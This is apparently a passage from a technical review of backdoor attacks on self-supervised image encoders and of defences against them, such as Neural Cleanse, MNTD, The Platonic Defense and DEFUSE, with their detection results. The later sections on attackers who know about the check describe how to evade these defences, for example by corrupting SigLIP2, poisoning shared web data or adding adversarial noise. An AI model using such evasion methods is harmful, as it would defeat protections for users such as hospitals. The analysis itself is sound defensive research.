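Neural Cleanse searches, for each class, for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign any image to that class. A class with a backdoor should need a much smaller pattern than the others. If s_k is the size of the pattern for class k, the anomaly index of class t is

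$$\frac{|s_t-\mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826\cdot\mathrm{MAD}(s)}$$

where the constant makes the median absolute deviation (MAD) comparable to a standard deviation. Neural Cleanse raises an alarm above 2. If the median pattern covers 60 pixels and the MAD is 10, a pattern of 25 pixels scores 2.36 and one of 40 pixels scores 1.35.

The backdoored classifiers scored 1.940 on traffic signs, 1.340 on house numbers and 1.251 on STL10, all below the detection limit. The traffic-sign score is close to the limit, but Jia and colleagues give no scores for classifiers built on a clean encoder, so it is unclear whether 1.940 is unusual.

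MNTD trains a meta-classifier to recognise backdoored models from their outputs on a few chosen inputs. Jia and colleagues trained 200 clean and 200 backdoored classifiers as examples, then tested 50 meta-classifiers on ten clean and ten backdoored classifiers for STL10. The average accuracy was 0.50, which is chance. They also adapted MNTD to examine encoders directly, and its accuracy was 0.52 on three clean and three backdoored encoders.

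These tests were small, and the twenty classifiers shared just two encoders, one clean and one backdoored. In the encoder version, the defender had only 2% of the pre-training images, about 1,000, to train the example encoders on. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that more examples might help, since the original MNTD experiments used up to 2,048 of each kind.

PatchGuard limits how much any small area of an image can influence the prediction, rather than looking for a backdoor. It also calculates a certified accuracy, the share of test images that it can guarantee to classify correctly whatever patch an attacker adds. The certified accuracy was 0% on all three tasks, so PatchGuard could not guarantee any prediction, though predictions could still be correct. The attack success rate fell from about 99% to between 46% and 60%. Jia and colleagues suspect that the guarantee is too cautious, because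 it allows for a different worst-case patch on every image, while a backdoor attacker uses the same one each time.

### Why the classifier is the wrong place to look

The user's classifier was trained on clean images with correct labels, so it should output "truck" when the encoder gives it a vector that resembles a truck's. The fault is in the encoder, and examining only the classifier would not reveal it. Jia and colleagues suspect that MNTD failed for this reason.

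It cannot be the whole explanation, because both detectors do run the backdoored encoder. Neural Cleanse looks for pixel patterns and MNTD feeds in images, so both have to run the encoder and classifier together. MNTD probably also failed because it was trained on classifiers backdoored through their own training, which is a different attack. Neural Cleanse compares the target class with the user's other classes, and a ten-class task gives it few to compare. Its score came closest to the detection threshold on traffic signs, the task with 43 classes. DECREE, which scans the encoder without using classes, does detect BadEncoder.

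The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* recommends scanning the encoder instead of relying on checks of the classifier. It warns that such scans need access to the encoder and can miss attacks that imitate clean features, such as DRUPE. A scan run right after the download may also miss a dormant backdoor like that of Jin and colleagues.

Checking images one at a time avoids some of these difficulties because it tests the encoder as the user runs it. BackdoorIDS needs only the suspect encoder, but with Huang and colleagues' default settings it takes about 190 passes through the encoder per image. *DetectViT* (2026) works only on vision transformers. It computes two scores from the attention matrices, which record how strongly each part of an image draws on the others, and flags an image if either is too high. It needs no training data, but it does need access to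 the model's internals. Two other methods from 2026 need only feature vectors from the suspect encoder, which they compare with the outputs of independent models.

### Checking whether encoders agree

*The Platonic Defense*, released in June 2026, can flag triggered images as well as repair their vectors. It is based on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that large encoders come to represent images in compatible ways. Chen and colleagues tested this hypothesis on eight models, including DINOv2 and CLIP, and found substantial agreement between their representations but hardly any between those of untrained copies. They argue that if trained encoders' representations of an image normally agree, disagreement is a sign of tampering.

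Vectors from different encoders have different lengths and coordinates, so the user cannot compare them directly. The method therefore trains a network to do it. Let z be the suspect encoder's vector for an image and r₁, …, r_K the vectors from K trusted encoders for the same image. A transformer processes them all together and returns h and h₁, …, h_K, and the energy E is defined by

$$-E(z,r_1,\dots,r_K)=\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{sim}(h,h_k)+\beta$$

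where α and β are learned numbers and α is positive. Low energy means that the encoders agree.

The network learns from clean images without labels. In a matched example, all vectors come from the same picture. In a mismatched one, some come from another picture, such as the suspect encoder's vector for a cat with the trusted encoders' vectors for a bridge. With four mismatched examples for each matched one, the loss is

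$$L=-\log\mathrm{sig}(-E^{+})-\sum_{m=1}^{4}\log\big(1-\mathrm{sig}(-E_m^{-})\big),\qquad \mathrm{sig}(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

where E⁺ is the energy of the matched example and the E⁻ are those of the mismatched ones. Suppose α is 10, β is −5, and the average similarity is 0.9 for the matched example and 0.1 for the others. The energies are then −4 and +4, and the loss is only 0.09.

Training uses no triggers. The method is meant to flag a cat image with a trigger as a mismatch, because the suspect encoder returns a banana's vector while the trusted encoders still return a cat's. DRUPE's disguise should not defeat the method, which, like DeDe, checks each vector against its own image.

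### What the mutual-information bound proves

Chen and colleagues prove that, for an ideal energy E*,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[E^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[E^*]\ \ge\ I(Z;R)$$

where I(Z; R) is the mutual information between the suspect encoder's vectors and the trusted ones. The more the trusted vectors reveal about the suspect vector, the larger the average gap in energy.

Positive mutual information is a much weaker condition than the Platonic hypothesis, though they describe it as exactly what the hypothesis asserts. Even two untrained networks share information when they process the same photo, since both outputs depend on it. Convergence probably adds a relation between the vectors that is simple enough to learn from a modest number of images.

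A second result covers individual images. If γ is the average gap and κ measures how widely the energies scatter, then the probability that a random mismatched example has a higher energy than a random matched one is at least

$$1-2\exp\Big(-\frac{\gamma^2}{8\kappa^2}\Big)$$

Chen and colleagues measured a gap of 3.24 for a CLIP encoder. The bound would be 0.99 if κ were 0.5, but negative and therefore uninformative if κ were 2. They note that a bounded energy always satisfies the assumption with κ equal to half its range. But γ cannot exceed the range, so the bound with that κ is never higher than −0.21. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the energies are known to cluster tightly.

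The larger limitation is that both results concern pictures mismatched at random, whereas an attacker chooses the target deliberately. Two random ImageNet pictures seldom show similar things, so the network gets little training in telling a Doberman from a Rottweiler. If a backdoor makes the encoder mistake one speed limit sign for another, or a malignant mole for a harmless one, the triggered image might produce almost the same energy as a clean one.

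### Repairing the features

For repair, the method trains a denoiser D to recover a clean vector z after adding noise ε of strength σ. The loss is

$$\lambda(\sigma)\,\big\lVert D(z+\sigma\varepsilon,\,r_1,\dots,r_K,\,\sigma)-z\big\rVert^2$$

where λ(σ) balances the noise levels. The stronger the noise, the more D has to rely on the trusted vectors. For a noisy vector z̃, the direction (D(z̃) − z̃)/σ² then points towards vectors that fit the trusted encoders' view. If one coordinate is 1.4, the denoiser predicts 1.0 and σ is 0.5, the direction is −1.6, so the value should fall. The program takes 20 such steps.

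The trusted vectors are essential to this, because DeDe's decoder can be used to detect a wrong vector but doesn't provide the right one. For comparison, Chen and colleagues tried to repair BadEncoder's vectors with that decoder, by adjusting each vector until the decoder rebuilt the image better. After 100 steps at one setting, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 22.5%, but accuracy on clean images also fell, from 88.4% to 47.4%. Accuracy on triggered images did not exceed 0.2% at any setting.

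The main tests covered seven attacks on a DINO transformer and two on a CLIP transformer. The trusted encoders were DINOv2 and the image encoder from SigLIP2, the successor to Google's SigLIP.

- On the seven DINO attacks, repair cut the average success rate from 99.18% to 3.43%. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.60% to 66.49%, and accuracy on clean images was 77.47%, slightly higher than without the defence.
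- On the two CLIP attacks, BadCLIP and false captions, the average success rate was 0.00% after repair, so it was zero for both. Accuracy was 64.03% on clean images and 54.80% on triggered ones.

Noisy Alignment was the hardest attack to remove, with a success rate of 18.2% after repair. The average was 3.43%, so no other attack on DINO, including DRUPE, can have had a rate above about 6%. Training one network for both detection and repair cut Noisy Alignment's success rate to 4.2%.

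The original attacks differ more from one another than these tests suggest. Chen and colleagues planted all seven DINO backdoors by fine-tuning an encoder that was already trained, even for attacks that normally work through poisoned data. That explains the average success rate of 99%, which SSL-Backdoor never came close to in its original experiments. A poisoned encoder that moves the embeddings of triggered images only part of the way to the target could be harder to detect.

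### Rebuilding the picture from its features

Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *DEFUSE*, a method released in August 2026, turn the feature vector back into a picture. If the suspect encoder describes a triggered cat as a banana, the new picture should show a banana. The user

1. takes Stable Diffusion XL, a public model that generates images by removing noise step by step, and replaces its text input with the suspect encoder's vectors,
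2. fine-tunes it on clean images, changing only the layers that read this input,
3. generates a new picture from the vector of each incoming image,
4. compares the new picture with the original and flags the image if they differ too much in meaning.

DINOv2 makes the comparison. With f′ for the suspect encoder, G for the generator and φ for DINOv2, the score is

$$s(x)=\mathrm{sim}\big(\varphi(x),\ \varphi(G(f'(x)))\big)$$

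and a score below the threshold, 0.1 by default, raises an alarm. Comparing pixels would not work well, because the vector does not record exactly where things are. Two pictures of the same breed of dog can differ in nearly every pixel. For BadEncoder, the probability that a triggered image looked more suspicious than a clean one was 0.931 with DINOv2 and 0.689 with pixel distance.

The table shows results on ImageNet pictures. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming half the test images contained a trigger. AUPRC combines precision and recall over all thresholds, and under the same assumption, random guessing would score 0.5.

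| Attack | Attack success rate, no defence | Triggered images caught | False alarms on clean images | AUPRC, DEFUSE | AUPRC, DeDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 51.2% | 85.2% | 20% | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| CTRL | 63.6% | 75.5% | 23% | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| BLTO | 87.2% | 86.8% | 20% | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| False captions (CLIP) | 95.2% | 98.0% | 8% | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| BadEncoder | 84.1% | 93.4% | 17% | 0.89 | 0.67 |
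| DRUPE | 99.8% | 80.2% | 14% | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| BadCLIP | 88.9% | 92.2% | 19% | 0.90 | 0.52 |

DEFUSE did best or joint best on every attack, but rejecting one clean image in five would be unacceptable in most applications. In a harder test, only 1% of the images carried a trigger and the defender could discard a tenth of all images. DEFUSE then caught 92.6% of the triggered images in the false-caption attack, 73.4% in BadCLIP and 39.4% in BadEncoder. Training an extra classifier to recognise the triggered images, using 10,000 clean ones as well, raised all three rates to at least 99.9%. A user who stores incoming images could try the same if the attacker uses the trigger often enough to supply examples.

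In the first row, DEFUSE flagged 85.2% of SSL-Backdoor's triggered images, although the attack worked on only 51.2%. The trigger may have moved many vectors without bringing them to the target class. Or the pasted square may lower the score by itself, because it appears in the original image but not in the rebuilt one. Running the same triggered images through a clean encoder would distinguish between these explanations.

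DeDe's results vary enough between studies to warrant caution about any detector's first results. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it caught only 38.1% of DRUPE's triggered images, far fewer than in its own paper or in the BackdoorIDS tests. They attribute this to their larger images, which were 224 pixels wide instead of 64. They also found that DeDe's decoder relies too much on the visible patches of the original image. When the trigger was only 4 pixels wide, the decoder's reconstructions closely resembled the originals even though the attack worked 96% of the time.

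DEFUSE is better at rejecting images than at repairing them. When the generator replaced each triggered image with a cleaned version, BadCLIP's success rate fell from 88.9% to zero, but accuracy on those images reached only 28.4%. Setting up the method also takes a lot of training, because each suspect encoder needs its own generator. One of the published *DEFUSE checkpoints* took 30,000 training steps for a single CLIP encoder.

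### When the attacker knows about the check

Both methods assume that the trusted models are clean. In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen and colleagues let the attacker corrupt some of four trusted encoders to test what happens when this assumption fails.

| Corrupted encoders | Accuracy on triggered images | Attack success rate after repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 | 58.9% | 0.0% |
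| SigLIP2 | 32.4% | 25.7% |
| DINOv2 and SigLIP2 | 4.1% | 70.3% |
| DINOv2, AIMv2 and VLM2Vec | 34.3% | 3.9% |
| All four | 0.0% | 100.0% |

They conclude that the defence usually tolerates one corrupted encoder, and two if the pair excludes SigLIP2 or the architectures are diverse enough. The figures support only the part about SigLIP2. The attack succeeded at least 46% of the time for every corrupted pair that included SigLIP2, but only 3.9% of the time when the other three encoders were all corrupted. SigLIP2 therefore has more influence on the vote than any other encoder, and an attacker would do best to concentrate on it.

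An attacker who can only fine-tune and upload altered copies would find it hard to corrupt an official release of SigLIP2, but one who poisons web data may find it easier. Separately trained encoders can share training images, so the same poisoned images could plant the same backdoor in both a suspect encoder and a trusted one, and both would then produce the same wrong output.

The attacker could also choose a trigger that fools the trusted encoders without altering them, such as one of the universal X-Transfer patterns. The Platonic experiments do not include a backdoor with such a trigger. Chen and colleagues tested a similar attack on DEFUSE, adding faint noise to triggered images so that the original and rebuilt images would look alike to DINOv2. This lowered the detection score to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. Adding random noise to the images before the check raised the score to 0.90,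 but an attacker who expected this defense could account for it when computing the faint noise.

DEFUSE was more robust when the attacker tampered with its generator's training images. Up to 30,000 triggered images, about 3% of the total, made little difference. Chen and colleagues think the generator already models ordinary images too well to learn the false association from so few triggered ones.

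### When the trusted models do not know the subject

A trusted encoder is useful only if it distinguishes the user's images. If DINOv2 gave all chest X-rays nearly the same vector, swapping one X-ray for another would hardly change the energy, and the user would miss a backdoor that changed a prediction from "pneumonia" to "healthy".

DEFUSE's results on specialised images look encouraging, but the tests may have been easier than a real attack. Using a generator fine-tuned only on ImageNet, it detected 87% of triggered chest X-rays with 17% false alarms, and 97% of triggered skin photographs with 8%. On two sets of aerial photographs, it detected 80% and 89%, with 2% and 10% false alarms. The usual target in the CLIP experiments was a banana. If that was also the target here, DEFUSE only had to distinguish an X-ray from a banana, which is easier than distinguishing between two diagnoses,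 as it would have to if somebody attacked a hospital.

Users can test for this weakness without any triggered images. They can pair the suspect encoder's vector for one of their own clean images with the trusted vectors for another, and check whether the energy rises. The two images should come from classes that an attacker would want to confuse. If the energy doesn't rise when an image of healthy lungs is paired with one of diseased lungs, the method offers no protection against an attack that makes the encoder confuse the two.

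Ordinary photographs can also trigger false alarms. Chen and colleagues found that, among 150,000 web images, DEFUSE's scores were lowest for crowded scenes, unclear subjects and pictures with text or symbols. An application that handles many such images will probably produce more false alarms than the ImageNet results suggest.

### Why not use the trusted encoder instead?

In the main Platonic experiment, the encoder under suspicion is DINO, so it would have been sensible to build the classifier on its stronger successor, DINOv2, instead. Chen and colleagues compare their method only with other defences, but a user who has trusted encoders also needs to see it compared with a classifier built directly on them.

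In the corruption test, accuracy after repair was almost the same whether the suspect encoder's own vector was clean or triggered. With four clean trusted encoders, it was 62.5% in both cases. With SigLIP2 corrupted, it was 32.7% for clean vectors and 32.4% for triggered ones. This suggests that the repaired vector came almost entirely from the trusted encoders.

A user who trusts a general encoder such as DINOv2 may still have reason to keep a specialist encoder they don't trust, because checking an answer can be easier than producing it. An encoder trained on millions of tissue slides may be much better than DINOv2 at grading tumours, while DINOv2 is still good enough to detect that a slide has acquired the features of something quite different. The user keeps the specialist's accuracy and uses DINOv2 only to flag suspicious inputs. Replacing an encoder can also be expensive, for example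 when a company has already stored its vectors for millions of pictures or trained a chatbot to use it.

This reply justifies detection more than repair, and it covers only gross errors. The more the specialist outperforms the trusted encoder, the more mistakes it can make that the trusted encoder cannot detect. An attacker who knows the field would aim for those mistakes.

Users with labelled data can instead train one linear probe on each encoder and send an image to a person whenever the two probes disagree. This method is simpler, and neither paper uses it as a baseline. If both probes were 95% accurate and made their errors independently, they would disagree on about one clean image in ten, which is a lower false-alarm rate than DEFUSE's for six of the seven attacks. The check would also respond only to changes that affect the user's own classes.
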